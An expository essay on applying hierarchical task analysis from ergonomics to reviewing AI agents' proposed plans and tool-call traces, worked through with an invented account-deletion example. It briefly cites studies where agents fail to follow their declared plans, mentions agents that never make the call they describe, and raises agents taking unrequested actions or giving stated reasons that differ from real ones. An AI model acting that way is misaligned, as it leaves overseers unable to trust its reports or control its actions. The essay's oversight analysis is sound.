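# Hierarchical task analysis as a way to review the plans of AI agents

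## Where the method comes from and what a reviewer of AI agents has to read

Hierarchical task analysis (HTA) is a method from human factors, or ergonomics, the study of how people work with machines. The analyst breaks the goal of a task into subgoals and writes down the rule for the order in which a worker pursues them. Practitioners call this rule a plan, or here an "HTA plan" to distinguish it from the list of steps an AI agent may propose. The aim is to find where the task may fail and suggest what to do about it.

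Psychologists devised HTA in the 1960s to train people who ran steelworks and chemical plants. Software agents built on language models now also carry out multi-step tasks, and someone has to check what they intend to do or have done. HTA could help if a reviewer can rewrite an agent's steps as a hierarchy of goals, and if agents make errors like those that analysts look for in human operators, but neither condition is obviously true.

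### Origins in process control

Before HTA, the usual way to study a job was the time-and-motion study, which records a worker's movements and how long each one takes. Frank and Lillian Gilbreth, two of its pioneers, used it to cut the motions a bricklayer made per brick from 18 to 5, and the pace rose from 120 to 350 bricks an hour. The method suited manual work such as bricklaying, where watching is enough because the worker repeats the same visible movements all day for the same purpose.

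*Hierarchical Task Analysis* (Annett, 2003) describes how automation in the 1950s reduced the physical effort in industrial and military jobs but increased the mental effort of monitoring and controlling complex machinery. The operator of a chemical process may sit almost still for an hour and then have to work out why a temperature is rising, so a record of hand movements misses nearly everything that matters. Annett, K. D. Duncan and colleagues at the University of Hull developed HTA for this kind of work, which is largely mental and seldom repeats exactly. Their immediate purpose was to train process operators in the steel and petrochemical industries. They published their first papers in 1967 and the first full statement of the method in 1971.

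The Hull group took up task analysis fairly early. In *‘1966 and all that’*, Waterson and Eason (2009) find that British ergonomics was still closely tied to work study in the 1950s and early 1960s, and that techniques such as task analysis appeared only by the end of the 1960s. They also report that ergonomists split in the later 1960s between the "knobs and dials" tradition and the "systems men". HTA leans towards the approach of the systems men, who treated the operator and the machine as a single system whose performance depends on both.

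One idea from that side concerns where to look for error. In 1951 the American psychologist Alphonse Chapanis described the performance of a human-machine system by how far its output deviates from the output its designers intended. Each component adds some error. If the errors of the components are uncorrelated, their variances (the average squared deviations) add up to the variance of the whole:

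$$\sigma_T^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \sigma_3^2 + \dots$$

Because the errors are squared, large ones dominate the total. If two components have typical errors of 3 and 1, the total variance is 9 + 1 = 10. Removing the smaller error reduces the total to 9, whereas halving the larger one reduces it to 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. Annett combines this with the idea that goals nest inside one another to get the basic strategy of HTA, which is to break the goal down step by step, find the subgoals where most of the error arises, and spend the effort there. The arithmetic requires uncorrelated errors, but errors are often correlated in a task where each step works on the result of the one before, since an early mistake affects everything after it. The advice to look for the big sources of error first still applies when the exact sum does not.

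### Describing a task and analysing it

The other main source of HTA is the work of R. B. Miller, an American psychologist who studied military equipment and the people who operated it. In *A Method For Man-machine Task Analysis*, Miller (1953) laid out a procedure for specialists who planned training. For each part of the job, the analyst recorded what the operator had to notice on the display, which controls to move, what to decide or remember, and how to tell whether a response had been adequate. The analyst also recorded "characteristic malpractices", the mistakes typical of the job.

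Annett begins his account of HTA with a distinction Miller drew in 1962 between a task description, which states what the worker does, and a task analysis, which is a procedure for finding sources of error and proposing remedies. Suppose a plant's instructions are to open the inlet valve, wait until the tank is full, and close the valve. That may be an accurate description, but an analyst would also ask how the operator knows the tank is full, what happens if the gauge sticks, and whether a second gauge would prevent an overflow more cheaply than extra training.

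Miller (1971), in *Development of a Taxonomy of Human Performance*, has the analyst ask questions about each step of a procedure, beginning with "What can the human do wrong here?" and going on to how likely the error is and how much it matters. He warns that anyone using such a scheme must be a skilled interpreter and that "a mechanical analyst will not do", because assigning behaviour to a category always takes human judgement at some point. He wrote this decades before anyone could ask a language model to do the labelling, so his argument about what the work demands is not evidence of how well a model would do it.

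Annett also distrusts plain lists of actions because they leave out what the actions are for. Such a list can still capture routine work, where the actions hardly vary. In complex work, people reach the same goal by different routes depending on the circumstances, so the list can mislead. Two operators may both be right while doing different things, or may do the same thing when only one of them has reason to. An analyst using HTA therefore identifies the goals of the task first, then adds the actions. How much detail the analyst records depends on the problem that prompted the analysis. Someone designing a control panel, for example, needs different information about a task than someone writing a training course for it.

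*Hierarchical task analysis* (Stanton, 2006) lists interface design, the division of work between people and machines, workload assessment and error prediction among the method's later applications. *New graphical and text-based notations for representing task decomposition hierarchies* (Huddlestone and Stanton, 2016) cites a description of HTA as perhaps the nearest thing to a universal technique of task analysis, and notes that many other human-factors methods either require an HTA or are easier to use once one exists. Error prediction is the application that matters most for reviewing agents. *What is Task Analysis?*, a fact sheet from the oil and gas industry group HPOG, explains that the hierarchy lets an analyst consider how the steps relate to one another and what would happen if somebody missed a whole group of them.

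### Agents, tool calls and traces

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes agents' typical work as writing and running code, managing files and completing tasks that span several applications. Anthropic adds that agents act with less human oversight than chatbots, which leaves more room for them to misread what the user wanted.

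A tool call is one request from the agent to outside software. It names a tool and gives the arguments the tool needs, and the software sends back a result. A call to a mail tool, for instance, might contain an address and a text, and the result might be a confirmation or an error message. The agent reads the result and chooses its next call. *PACT* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, treats a complete run as a series of turns with a final answer at the end. In each turn the model writes out some reasoning and makes a tool call, and the result is added to the record before the next turn. This record, together with any messages between the agent and the user, is a trace. The calls and results show what happened. Any explanation of what a call was for is in the reasoning or the messages, where the model may have stated the purpose well, badly or not at all. A trace can therefore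 have the same gap that Annett criticized in lists of actions.

A proposed plan is the list of steps that an agent offers before it acts. Many agents never produce one. They decide on one tool call, look at the result and then decide on the next, a pattern called ReAct. *Osprey* (2025), which presents a framework for running agents on particle accelerator control systems, argues that this pattern offers few natural points for human oversight before a costly or irreversible action. Osprey agents therefore generate the whole sequence of steps before they call any tool.

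An agent may not follow the plan it proposed. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives instructions for checking this. For every step in the plan, the auditor looks up which tool the agent actually used and whether the step was complete, partial or skipped. The auditor must also watch for an agent that keeps rewriting the description of a task but never makes the call that would carry it out. The score measures only adherence to the plan, so an agent that follows a bad plan scores well. A reviewer needs another test to judge whether the steps were the right ones.

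An invented example will serve for all the concepts that follow. An agent has the task of deleting customer accounts that nobody has used for two years, after warning their owners. It proposes eight calls:

1. Query the unused accounts, which gives list A.
2. Export list A as a backup.
3. Draft a warning.
4. Send the warning to everyone on list A.
5. Wait 14 days and read the replies.
6. Remove the customers who object, which gives list B.
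7. Delete the accounts on list A.
8. Post a summary.

In Miller's terms, this is a description. Each line has a verb and an object, and the lines are listed in the order the agent plans to carry them out.

### When the review takes place

A reviewer can step in before the agent acts, while it runs, or after it has finished, and has different material to read at each stage. Before the run, the reviewer of the deletion task has the eight lines and the original request. Nobody yet knows how many accounts list A will contain or how the warning will be worded. Osprey lets the operators of an accelerator approve, edit or reject individual steps at this stage. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a check that the agent itself must make before the run. If the steps leave open a choice with serious consequences, the agent must ask the user before starting any work that depends on the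 answer.

During the run, the reviewer sees real arguments and real results. Someone who holds back call 4 of the example can read the finished warning and count the addresses before deciding whether to stop it. *AgentClick* (2026) presents a tool for this kind of intervention, which lets the user correct email drafts and proposed plans. In *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026), the reviewer is a language model. The experimenters froze every agent turn that contained tool calls and sent it to review with a probability of one half, to compare reviewed turns with unreviewed ones. In the simulated-phone part of the study, the reviewing model was given the conversation, the proposed calls and the rules of the tools, but not the phone's hidden state. It could approve the calls or replace them with a single call or a reply to the user. Similarly, human reviewers often see the request but not the database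 it will change.

After the run, the reviewer has a trace to read. In the example the emails have already gone out by then, but review can still catch a false report of success or prevent a repetition. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* requires a check of the results whenever the agent has executed a plan and, by default, also after ten tool calls or five minutes of execution. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) tested how well people judge completed runs, shown either as a chat or as a workflow. In one task the agent had to add new reviews to a spreadsheet. It correctly read the reviews already there, but did not use them to filter out old reviews before writing to the sheet. A reviewer who only ticked off the calls would have missed the error, because the agent did both the reading and the writing.

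Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some indication of how much of this review takes place in ordinary use. It draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them through its coding agent, Claude Code. According to The Decoder's report on the results, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users tend to approve each step and interrupt the agent in about 5 percent of work steps, while experienced users let it run and interrupt in about 9 percent. Among customers who build on the company's models directly, some form of human oversight covered 87 percent of tool calls in simple tasks and 67 percent in complex ones. "Some form of oversight" may mean no more than a click on an approval button, so these figures probably overstate how much careful reading takes place. Oversight was also lower in the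 complex tasks, where an error is likely to be hardest to spot.

Meanwhile, the tasks are getting longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of task that agents can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. Since May 2026 it has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, a sign that the best agents have reached the limit of what the test can measure. The record of such long tasks can itself be very long, and most of its entries may be small. *HyperTool* (2026) points out that under the standard interface, a job with *k* dependent tool operations takes *k* separate calls, and every intermediate result goes into the trace.

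Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentTrails* that the chronological logs in which developers usually store agent runs obscure which action depended on which earlier result. This problem grows with the length of the log. In the eight lines of the deletion task, a patient reader can trace lists A and B from call to call by eye. With several hundred entries, the reader would have to rebuild those connections before asking what could go wrong at each step.

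## Goals and operations

A reviewer has to know what a step should achieve before asking what could go wrong with it. Annett recommends stating a goal as a specific state of affairs, either an event or a value that someone can observe. For example, "Delete the unused accounts" names an activity, while its goal might be that the database holds no accounts inactive for two years, except those whose owners objected to deletion. Anyone with access to the database and the owners' replies can check whether that is true.

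Writing the goal out like this raises questions that are easy to miss when the task is given only as a verb. For example, somebody has to decide whether an account counts as unused if the customer has not logged in for two years but still pays a monthly subscription. Annett has the analyst ask everyone with a stake in the task what objective evidence would show that the goal has been attained, and what would follow from failing to attain it. He warns that people often answer the first question by describing the operator's behaviour instead of the outcome. If they cannot answer in objective terms at all, he takes it that they are unclear about the purpose of the system, which puts the whole analysis in doubt. In the deletion task, the person who instructed the agent and the person responsible for subscription income may want slightly different things, and it is better to find that out before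 the agent starts.

### The test-operate-test-exit unit

The pairing of a goal with a test comes from psychology. Behaviourists had explained learned behaviour by the reflex arc, in which a stimulus sets off a response. In *Plans and the structure of behavior*, George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram (1960) argued that something between the stimulus and the response must organise experience and include a way of monitoring what happens. They proposed a loop called TOTE ("test, operate, test, exit") as the basic unit of behaviour.

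Their classic example is hammering a nail. The carpenter checks whether the nail is flush with the wood. If it is not, the carpenter hammers and checks again, repeating this loop until the nail is flush. The loop does not specify the number of blows, so it works for both pine, which may take three, and oak, which may take ten. A list of movements recorded on pine would leave the nail sticking out of the oak.

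The basic unit of HTA is the operation, a term Annett uses as a synonym for "TOTE unit". An operation consists of a goal, the circumstances that activate the goal (the input), the activity that helps to attain it (the action) and the conditions that show it has been attained (the feedback). When someone hammers a nail, the goal is for the nail to sit flush. The input is the sight of a nail that sticks out, the action is hammering, and the feedback is the sight of a flush nail. Here the input and feedback are two outcomes of the same test, which first shows an error and then shows that the error is gone. Other inputs have little to do with error, such as the arrival of a customer, which prompts a supermarket cashier to start dealing with purchases.

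Finding the input can take work. Annett recalls a case in which even skilled operators could not say which cues they used to make an important decision. An experiment that blocked one source of information after another showed that they were unknowingly listening to the machinery rather than looking at the product.

Formally, the action is a rule for turning an error into a correction. When someone steers a pointer to follow a moving target, an equation can give the correction for an error of a given size and direction. Most instructions are much less precise. They use a verb and rely on the reader to know what it means. Annett points out that verbs such as "chamfer" and "defragment" may need redescription, in which the analyst replaces an operation with its suboperations. In a customer database, even "delete" could mean either erasing a record or only marking it inactive.

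Annett says that this definition applies equally to human and machine operators, which supports using it for AI agents. The analyst still has to find a goal and a test in what the agent proposes or leaves behind.

### Breaking down a goal

A goal may need breaking down because it has several criteria. Annett's example is arriving at a destination with the least effort and without injury. A traveller can meet one of these criteria and fail another. A goal may also have subgoals that must be achieved first, such as reaching the station and boarding the right train. Both kinds of breakdown are called decomposition in HTA, but the reviewer has to check different things for each.

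The eight lines of the deletion task describe only the steps, which are to get a list, warn the owners, collect the objections and delete the accounts. They omit the criteria, such as that nobody loses an account they still use. No single line can ensure this, because a bad query, an overlooked reply or the wrong list at the end could each violate it. A reviewer who approves the lines one at a time may therefore never consider it.

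Subgoals can have subgoals of their own. Wingren, Andersson and colleagues (2025) set out the nail example as a small HTA in *Using role-play and Hierarchical Task Analysis for designing human-robot interaction*, a preprint about a pharmacy robot. Goal 0 is to hammer the nail into the plank. Its subgoals are to steady the nail (1) and to hammer (2), and hammering divides into raising the hammer (2.1) and striking (2.2). Wingren and colleagues then ask why there should be two subgoals and not three, and how flush the nail has to be. The second question, like the question of what counts as an unused account, is for the people who set the goal. The first question has no single answer, but HTA has a check that rules out some bad divisions.

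According to Annett, suboperations should be mutually exclusive and should together completely define the operation above them. In Shepherd's analysis of a supermarket checkout, which Annett reproduces, the cashier carries out "obtain payment" by establishing the method of payment and then dealing with cash, a charge card, a credit card or a cheque. These alternatives are mutually exclusive and exhaustive if every payment falls under exactly one of them. The list would be incomplete if a customer could also pay with a gift voucher.

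Where all the subgoals have to be reached, the requirement works differently. Write $G$ for the goal and $g_1$ to $g_n$ for its subgoals, each of which is either true or false at a given moment. The set is exhaustive if

$$g_1 \land g_2 \land \dots \land g_n \Rightarrow G$$

that is, if the goal holds whenever all the subgoals hold. Annett also expects each subgoal to make a unique contribution, so none of them should follow from the rest. This notation is only a gloss on his wording, but it shows that the subgoals must hold together at the end. It is not enough for each to have been true at some point.

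The deletion task fails this check because no step looks for activity again just before the deletion, an omission that is hard to see from the list of calls. Suppose that on the tenth day a customer reads the warning and, instead of replying, logs in and places an order. The account belonged on list A on the first day, and no objection has been made that would take it off, so the agent will delete an active account even if every call works as intended. The missing step becomes apparent once "these accounts are unused" is treated as a state that has to hold at the moment of deletion.

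Annett also distinguishes active goals, which someone is pursuing now, from latent goals, which someone would pursue if certain conditions arose. Restoring an account after a mistaken deletion is a latent goal. It is the only reason for call 2, the backup, although the proposal never mentions restoring anything. Other latent goals have no step in the proposal. For example, the agent ought to stop and ask if the query returned half the customer base, but none of the eight lines covers this. The rules that make a latent goal active belong to the HTA plan.

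Stanton writes that HTA has only three governing principles: a task is an operation defined by its goal, the analyst can break an operation down into suboperations with measurable subgoals, and an operation includes its suboperations, whatever order they come in. Huddlestone and Stanton summarise the Hull group's 1971 statement in much the same terms and add that the analyst has to identify what triggers each suboperation and what ends it. Inclusion is easy to confuse with sequence because numbers can show both. Annett numbers suboperations in the order the analyst describes them, which need not be the order anyone carries them out in. The agent's numbers from 1 to 8 give only a sequence, so they do not show that drafting the warning and sending it are both parts of warning the owners.

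### Why a list of actions is not enough

The same action can serve different goals. Suppose the agent in the example runs exactly the same query for unused accounts at the start and again after the deletion. The agent first runs it to find out which accounts qualify, so any number of results may be correct. It runs it again to check that the deletion worked, so the query should return only the accounts whose owners objected. Someone who reads only the actions can't tell whether a result of 400 accounts is normal or a sign of a problem.

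Different operations can also achieve the same goal. In Shepherd's analysis, a cashier can enter a price by scanning a bar code, keying in an item code or typing the price by hand.

Annett contrasts two ways of describing a task, "do x" and "achieve state x", and attributes some of the neglect of feedback to the first. People who write instructions as actions may assume that any action they can name is simple and will be done correctly. A program can contain the same assumption. Wingren and colleagues show how each goal in their HTA can become a state in the robot's software. In their deliberately simple example, the robot enters a state called "Greet", asks how it can help and moves straight on to the state for identifying the customer's need. "Greet" is complete as soon as the robot has spoken. If the goal was for the customer to know that the robot was ready to help, the program would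 also have to check for a reaction.

Tools for language-model agents can also use the name HTA without adopting its unit of analysis. *Human Tool* (2026) proposes a way for agents to ask people for help, and its prompt includes a step named "Hierarchical Task Analysis". The model must state an overall goal, break it into major tasks and subtasks, and label each as work for the AI or for the user. It marks a finished task with a tick and its concrete outcome, which is better than a tick alone. The resulting hierarchy shows which tasks belong together, but the format has no place for the outcome that would count as success, so reviewers must supply their own tests.

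### A tool call beside an operation

The table compares the four parts of an operation with the contents of a tool call. The example is call 4, which sends the warning to everyone on list A.

| Part of the operation | Nearest thing in a tool call | In call 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: the state to reach | No field. The user's request or the agent's messages may state it. | Every owner knows about the deletion and can still object. |
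| Input: what activates the goal | No field. Earlier entries show what came before the call. | List A is complete and the text of the warning is ready. |
| Action: what the operator does | The tool name and the arguments | The mail tool, the addresses and the text |
| Feedback: what shows that the goal is attained | The returned result, which reports what the tool did | "All messages accepted", where the goal needs evidence that they reached the owners |

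A tool call specifies the action more fully than the other three parts of an operation. An HTA written for people may give only a verb for the action, whereas the call gives the exact addresses and text. A reviewer can compare the list of accounts in a deletion call with the list the agent should have used, while an observer of a human operator usually has less detail to check. The other three parts take more work to identify. The trace shows that the draft came before the email, but this doesn't establish that the draft prompted the email. A reviewer can often infer the goal from the user's request, or from the agent's own explanation if there is one, though the agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

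Software can hold these missing fields. In hierarchical task network planning, an older branch of AI that also breaks tasks into subtasks, basic actions include such information explicitly. *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* (2026) gives the example of loading a package into a truck, an action with preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and effects, which describe how the world changes afterwards. Larger tasks can have the same annotations, so that a program can verify whether a task was accomplished.

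A precondition differs slightly from an input in HTA. A precondition specifies when an action is possible, whereas an input is a sign that an operator should pursue the goal. For example, a truck may be ready all day without anyone having a reason to load it. Similarly, an effect is a result predicted from the planner's model, whereas feedback is what someone observes. Specifying preconditions and effects for an agent's tools would supply much of the missing information, but a reviewer would still want evidence that the predicted effect had occurred.

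### Calls that are hard to place

A tool can correctly report "success" when the goal is still unmet. After call 4, the mail server may accept every message, but people who have ignored an account for two years may well have abandoned its email address too, leaving some owners uninformed. Bounced messages might reveal this hours later. Annett describes a similar delay in process control, where an operator lowers the temperature of a vessel and only a later laboratory test shows how this affected the product. If the agent takes the server's reply as its feedback, it will treat these owners' silence as consent.

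Call 7 has a different fault. It deletes the accounts on list A instead of those on list B, which call 6 has just made by removing the customers who objected. The deletion tool may correctly report that it removed every account it received, but this result cannot show that the agent passed it the wrong list, because the tool never received list B. The feedback has to come from another source, such as comparing the two lists before the deletion or querying afterwards for the accounts of customers who objected. The operation "remove the accounts that qualify" then takes at least two calls, one to delete and one to check.

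A single call can also serve two goals. In one warning, the agent tells owners what will happen and asks them to object if they want to keep their accounts. If the agent sends it from an address that does not accept replies, it may achieve the first goal and make the second impossible. An analyst can write two operations that share one action. This does not break the rule that suboperations must be mutually exclusive, because a goal defines an operation and these two goals differ. Conversely, a query tool that returns 100 accounts at a time would need four calls to list 400, all within one operation. A reviewer therefore cannot build a hierarchy by giving each call its own box.

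Some calls only gather information and change nothing outside the agent. HTA can handle these because knowing something is also a state. Annett reproduces an analysis of an anti-submarine team on a warship in which one operation, the "chart check", aims only to establish whether a possible submarine is really a known feature such as a rock, a wreck or a pipeline. An officer plots the position, the radar team checks for returns on that bearing, others look for themselves, and all report back. The check attains its goal whether or not it finds a known feature. If it finds none, the team responds to the contact as a threat. If the reports conflict, the goal has not been attained and the team investigates further.

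The same reasoning applies to an agent's searches. If the agent looks for objections and finds none, there may be none, or it may have searched the wrong mailbox. The goal is to know who objected, so the feedback has to include some sign that the search covered the places where objections would arrive. *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (2025) shows one way to write down such a goal. Its task network for booking a flight includes a step for understanding the flight-search tool, with the stated effect that "notes contains details about flights tool methods inputs and outputs". A reviewer can check this by opening the notes, but notes full of wrong details would also satisfy the stated effect. A stricter version would require something the agent could do only if the details were right, such as running a search without errors.

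The last difficult case is a call that seems to have no parent goal. Suppose the trace of the deletion task also contains a call that changes customers' marketing preferences. The analyst may have overlooked a goal, in which case Annett's procedure is to go back to the people with a stake in the task and correct the analysis. Or the agent may have done something nobody asked for. A reviewer can make almost any call look justified by inventing a respectable purpose for it, such as keeping customer records up to date. To guard against this, the reviewer can imagine the call removed. If the main goal would still be met, with all its criteria, the call contributed nothing to it and needs some other justification.

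By that test, the backup in call 2 looks superfluous too, since the accounts can be deleted and their owners properly warned without it. Most reviewers would want to keep it and would add a criterion that the company can reverse a mistaken deletion. But if the company is deleting these accounts because it should no longer hold the customers' data, a full copy in an export file means it still holds that data. The call and its result would be the same in both cases, so the reviewer has to ask the person who made the request why the accounts should be deleted.

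## Plans: the rules that govern order

Annett defines a plan in HTA as the rule, or set of rules, for the order in which someone should carry out an operation's suboperations. Breaking a goal into subgoals does not by itself determine this order.

The agent's proposed plan for the deletion task is the eight lines it wrote for a single run, in a single order. An HTA plan, by contrast, covers every occasion on which someone carries out a particular operation, including when a customer objects or the query finds no accounts. A hierarchy needs one HTA plan for each operation that the analyst breaks down.

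A set of lecture slides, *task models*, illustrates this with cleaning a house. The suboperations are to get the vacuum cleaner out (1), get the right attachment (2), clean the rooms (3), empty the dust bag (4) and put everything away (5). The plan is to do 1, 2, 3 and 5 in that order, and to do 4 when the bag gets full. Someone who simply followed the numbers in order would empty the bag once, after cleaning all the rooms, even if it filled up in the first room.

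### How a plan makes goals active

The table gives a small example of each type of plan, with the symbols that Annett and his colleagues used when they analyzed a naval team.

| Type of plan | Example from the deletion task | Symbol | Subgoals that become active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | Draft the warning, then send it. | > | One at a time, each when the operator has attained the one before |
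| Selection by condition | If the owner objects, keep the account. Otherwise delete it. | / | Only those that the condition picks out, while the rest stay latent |
| Parallel pursuit | Keep list A up to date while watching for replies. | + | Two or more at the same time |
| Free order | Export the backup and draft the warning. | : | All of them, in whatever order suits the operator |
| Repetition | Fetch 100 accounts at a time until none are left. | none | The same ones again, until the condition holds |

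Annett explains activation for only the first three types, so the entries for free order and repetition extend his account. He gives no symbol for repetition, which analysts usually write out in words such as "repeat from 1".

In a fixed sequence, the next goal becomes active when the operator attains the previous one, and finishing an action doesn't guarantee that. An agent that starts the 14-day wait as soon as the mail server accepts the warnings breaks this rule, because the warnings may not have reached their recipients.

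Selection requires the operator to know which condition holds. Annett points out that plans can demand extensive knowledge, for instance of the environment, the machine's limits or the safety rules. To apply the condition "if the owner objects", the agent has to decide whether a customer's reply, such as "I'm abroad until March, please don't touch anything" or just "Who is this?", is an objection. The proposed plan doesn't show how the agent will decide.

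A parallel plan applies when the main goal requires attaining two or more subgoals at the same time. Annett notes that this divides a person's attention, or requires members of a team to share information. An agent that makes one call at a time can only alternate between the goals, so the reviewer should check how often it returns to each one. An agent that sleeps for two weeks and then reads the mailbox is pursuing the goals in sequence.

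Most real plans mix several types, according to *task models*, and waiting is hard to place in any of them. The slides suggest treating waiting as a task if the person is actively waiting, and as part of the plan if an event ends it, such as an alarm or a reply. In call 5 ("wait 14 days and read the replies"), the passing of 14 days is an event that belongs in the plan, but reading the replies is an operation with its own goal.

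### Numbers and symbols

The top goal is numbered 0, its suboperations are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the suboperations of 2 are 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. Each extra digit marks one level further down.

The symbols can compress a plan into a few characters. In the naval analysis, a team has to identify threats while responding to them, which Annett writes as [1+2]. He writes the response itself as [1/2>3>4>5/6]. The team makes an urgent attack (1) if the threat is immediate, such as a torpedo. Otherwise it carries out 3 to 5, and it goes to 6 if it loses contact. The string omits all these conditions. It also doesn't show where each alternative ends, so someone reading from left to right could conclude that operation 3 follows the urgent attack. The symbols can remind people of a plan they already know, but a reviewer checking the conditions needs the plan in words.

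### Reading the supermarket checkout

Shepherd's analysis of a supermarket checkout, which Annett reproduces as both a diagram and a table, shows how the plans work together. The top box of the diagram is operation 0, "carry out supermarket checkout operations", and there are five boxes below it. Under plan 0, the cashier sets the till at the start of the shift, deals with the purchases when a customer arrives, and completes the till operations at the end of the shift. The cashier also cleans the conveyor if something spills on it, and refers a problem to the supervisor if the cashier cannot deal with it.

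Almost nothing in this plan follows a fixed sequence. Operation 2, dealing with purchases, starts every time a customer arrives, perhaps a few hundred times in a shift. Operations 4 and 5 may stay inactive all day. However, the five boxes look like a to-do list when read from left to right.

Below "deal with customers' purchases" are six more boxes. The cashier initialises the till, finds out whether the customer wants help with packing and, if so, gets help. The cashier then moves the goods along, prices them and obtains payment. Pricing has a loop in which the cashier selects an item, establishes how to price it and enters the price, repeating these steps until there are no more items. The cashier then establishes the total and exits the plan. Entering the price has its own flowchart, which tests whether the goods are loose, whether the bar code is missing and whether it fails to read.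 Payment combines the choice between cash, cards and cheques with a loop: if there is a problem with authorisation, the cashier establishes the method of payment again.

The table lists the same operations and plans, one under another. A second column records whether the analyst breaks each operation down further, and a third holds notes. The notes on the checkout mostly concern training, such as helping cashiers tell types of card apart. For "refer to supervisor", the analyst notes that supervisors are not always at their desks. This matters because, under plan 0, every problem that can't be solved another way goes to a supervisor. A rule that an agent should stop and ask the user has the same weakness if the user is asleep. Annett finds that the diagram makes the structure clearer and the table saves space, and analysts typically use both.

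Reading the plans aloud also reveals a mistake in plan 2. In both the diagram and the table, the condition "If there is a spillage" is followed by the number 6. But operation 6 at that level is "obtain payment", so a cashier who followed the plan literally would take payment only when there was a spillage. The condition probably came from plan 0, where a spillage leads to cleaning the conveyor. All six boxes are correct, so a reviewer who checked only the boxes would miss the mistake.

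### Why plans are hard to read

Such slips are easy to overlook because the plan refers to operations by number, so the reader has to look up what each number means. Huddlestone and Stanton examine this difficulty using cognitive load theory, which is about the demands that information places on working memory. Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the task itself, germane load helps the reader understand, and extraneous load comes from poor presentation.

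They find two sources of extraneous load in the usual HTA notations. The first is representational holding, where the reader has to keep the plan in mind while matching it to the boxes. Symbols can make this harder for occasional readers, who may also need to consult a key. The second is redundancy. By convention, analysts underline every operation they do not break down further, and one aircraft analysis has 47 underlines for 47 subgoals. The word "exit" at the end of a plan is also redundant, because finishing the suboperations already returns the reader to the level above.

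The worst redundancy is repeated detail. In an analysis of a Boeing 737's descent, the pilot throttles back five times and lowers the flaps five times, and the actions are the same each time except for the speed or flap setting. Describing them in full takes 35 boxes, only seven of which contain new information. An analyst who later corrects one copy may also forget to correct the other four.

Huddlestone and Stanton propose a notation without separate plans. Each condition, such as "repeat until on gate heading" or "if speed too low", goes in a rounded box directly above the operation it controls. A double line joins parallel operations, and brackets surround those that can come in any order. The analyst describes a recurrent operation once, gives it a label such as R1, and uses that label wherever the operation occurs, as a programmer would use a subroutine. A parameter supplies whatever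 differs, so "throttle back" can appear several times with different required speeds.

The deletion task could use a recurrent operation for finding accounts that are unused on a given date. The agent would carry it out on the first day and again, with a new date, just before the deletion. Because both uses refer to one description, a reviewer would have to check only once whether paying subscribers count as unused.

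Huddlestone and Stanton had no user tests to show that people read or write the new notation faster, and they call for such studies. But a mistake in their own example supports their argument. Their table gives "increase speed" and "decrease speed" the same number, which does little harm because each has its condition written directly above it and no plan refers to the number. In the conventional notation, the duplicate would have made the plan ambiguous.

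### What a numbered list leaves out

An agent's proposed plan usually resembles the boxes without the plans. Line 5 of the deletion task shows how much this can conceal. Written as an HTA plan, the work of handling replies might look like this:

```
5  Handle the owners' replies
   Plan 5: Every day, do 1. For each reply: if it is an objection, do 2;
           if it is a question, do 3. Stop after 14 days,
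           unless a question is still open.
   1  Read the new replies
   2  Record that the owner objects
   3  Answer the question
```

The original line omits the loop ("every day"), the two conditions and the rule for stopping. It also doesn't indicate that this work should go on alongside something else, such as looking for bounced messages. An agent working from the eight lines has to settle all these points while it runs, one tool call at a time. It might answer a customer's question on the thirteenth day and delete the account on the fourteenth, before the customer has had time to react. A reviewer who approved the list in advance would have had no chance to object to that.

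Better list formats recover some of this. The agenda in *Human Tool* marks each task as complete, in progress or waiting for the user, and lists what the user needs to do. These marks show progress, but they include no rule for what happens if the user says no. Keeping the levels of a plan may also help the agent. In experiments for *From Coarse to Fine* (2026), agents completed tasks significantly more accurately when the prompt contained the whole plan hierarchy than when it contained only the lowest level.

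Agents may not follow even the order that a list does specify. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write plans and then work through them in an ordinary step-by-step loop. A rule-based checker looked for every declared step in the declared order and allowed extra actions in between. On three of four benchmarks, the models kept to the declared structure in 12 to 45 percent of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. (The paper's abstract puts the lower end at 22 percent, but its results table includes the 12 percent figure.) On the fourth, WebArena, the range was 42 to 68 percent. The models followed longer plans less often. For one model on a web-browsing benchmark, the share fell from 73 percent for the shortest plans to 6 percent for those with more than ten steps.

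Part of this may reflect the list format rather than bad behaviour. If an agent skips "send a reminder" because every owner has already replied, it breaks the declared sequence but does the right thing. With only a bare list, the checker cannot tell this from carelessness. If the plan had included the condition "if some owners have not replied", skipping the step would count as following the plan.

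### Hierarchical task networks

Other fields also break tasks into smaller ones and have their own ways of writing down order. To compare them, take one small part of the deletion task, which is to settle what happens to a single account on the last day. In HTA it might look like this:

```
0  Settle one account
   Plan 0: Do 1 and 2 in any order. If either finds something, do 3.
           Otherwise, do 4.
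   1  Look for an objection from the owner
   2  Look for activity since the warning
   3  Keep the account
   4  Delete the account
```

The goal is that the account still exists if its owner has objected or used it, and has been deleted if not. In Annett's notation, the plan is [1:2>3/4].

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the branch of AI whose preconditions and effects came up earlier, looks similar on the page, but its reader is a program. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) describes tasks as activities to perform. The planner replaces each compound task with simpler ones until only directly executable actions remain. It does this with methods. In *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (2025), a method is a triple of a task, its preconditions and its subtasks. The account then becomes:

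```
Task settle(a)
   Method keep     if not qualifies(a)   subtasks: markKept(a)
   Method remove   if qualifies(a)       subtasks: deleteAccount(a)

Action deleteAccount(a)
   precondition: exists(a)     effect: not exists(a)
```

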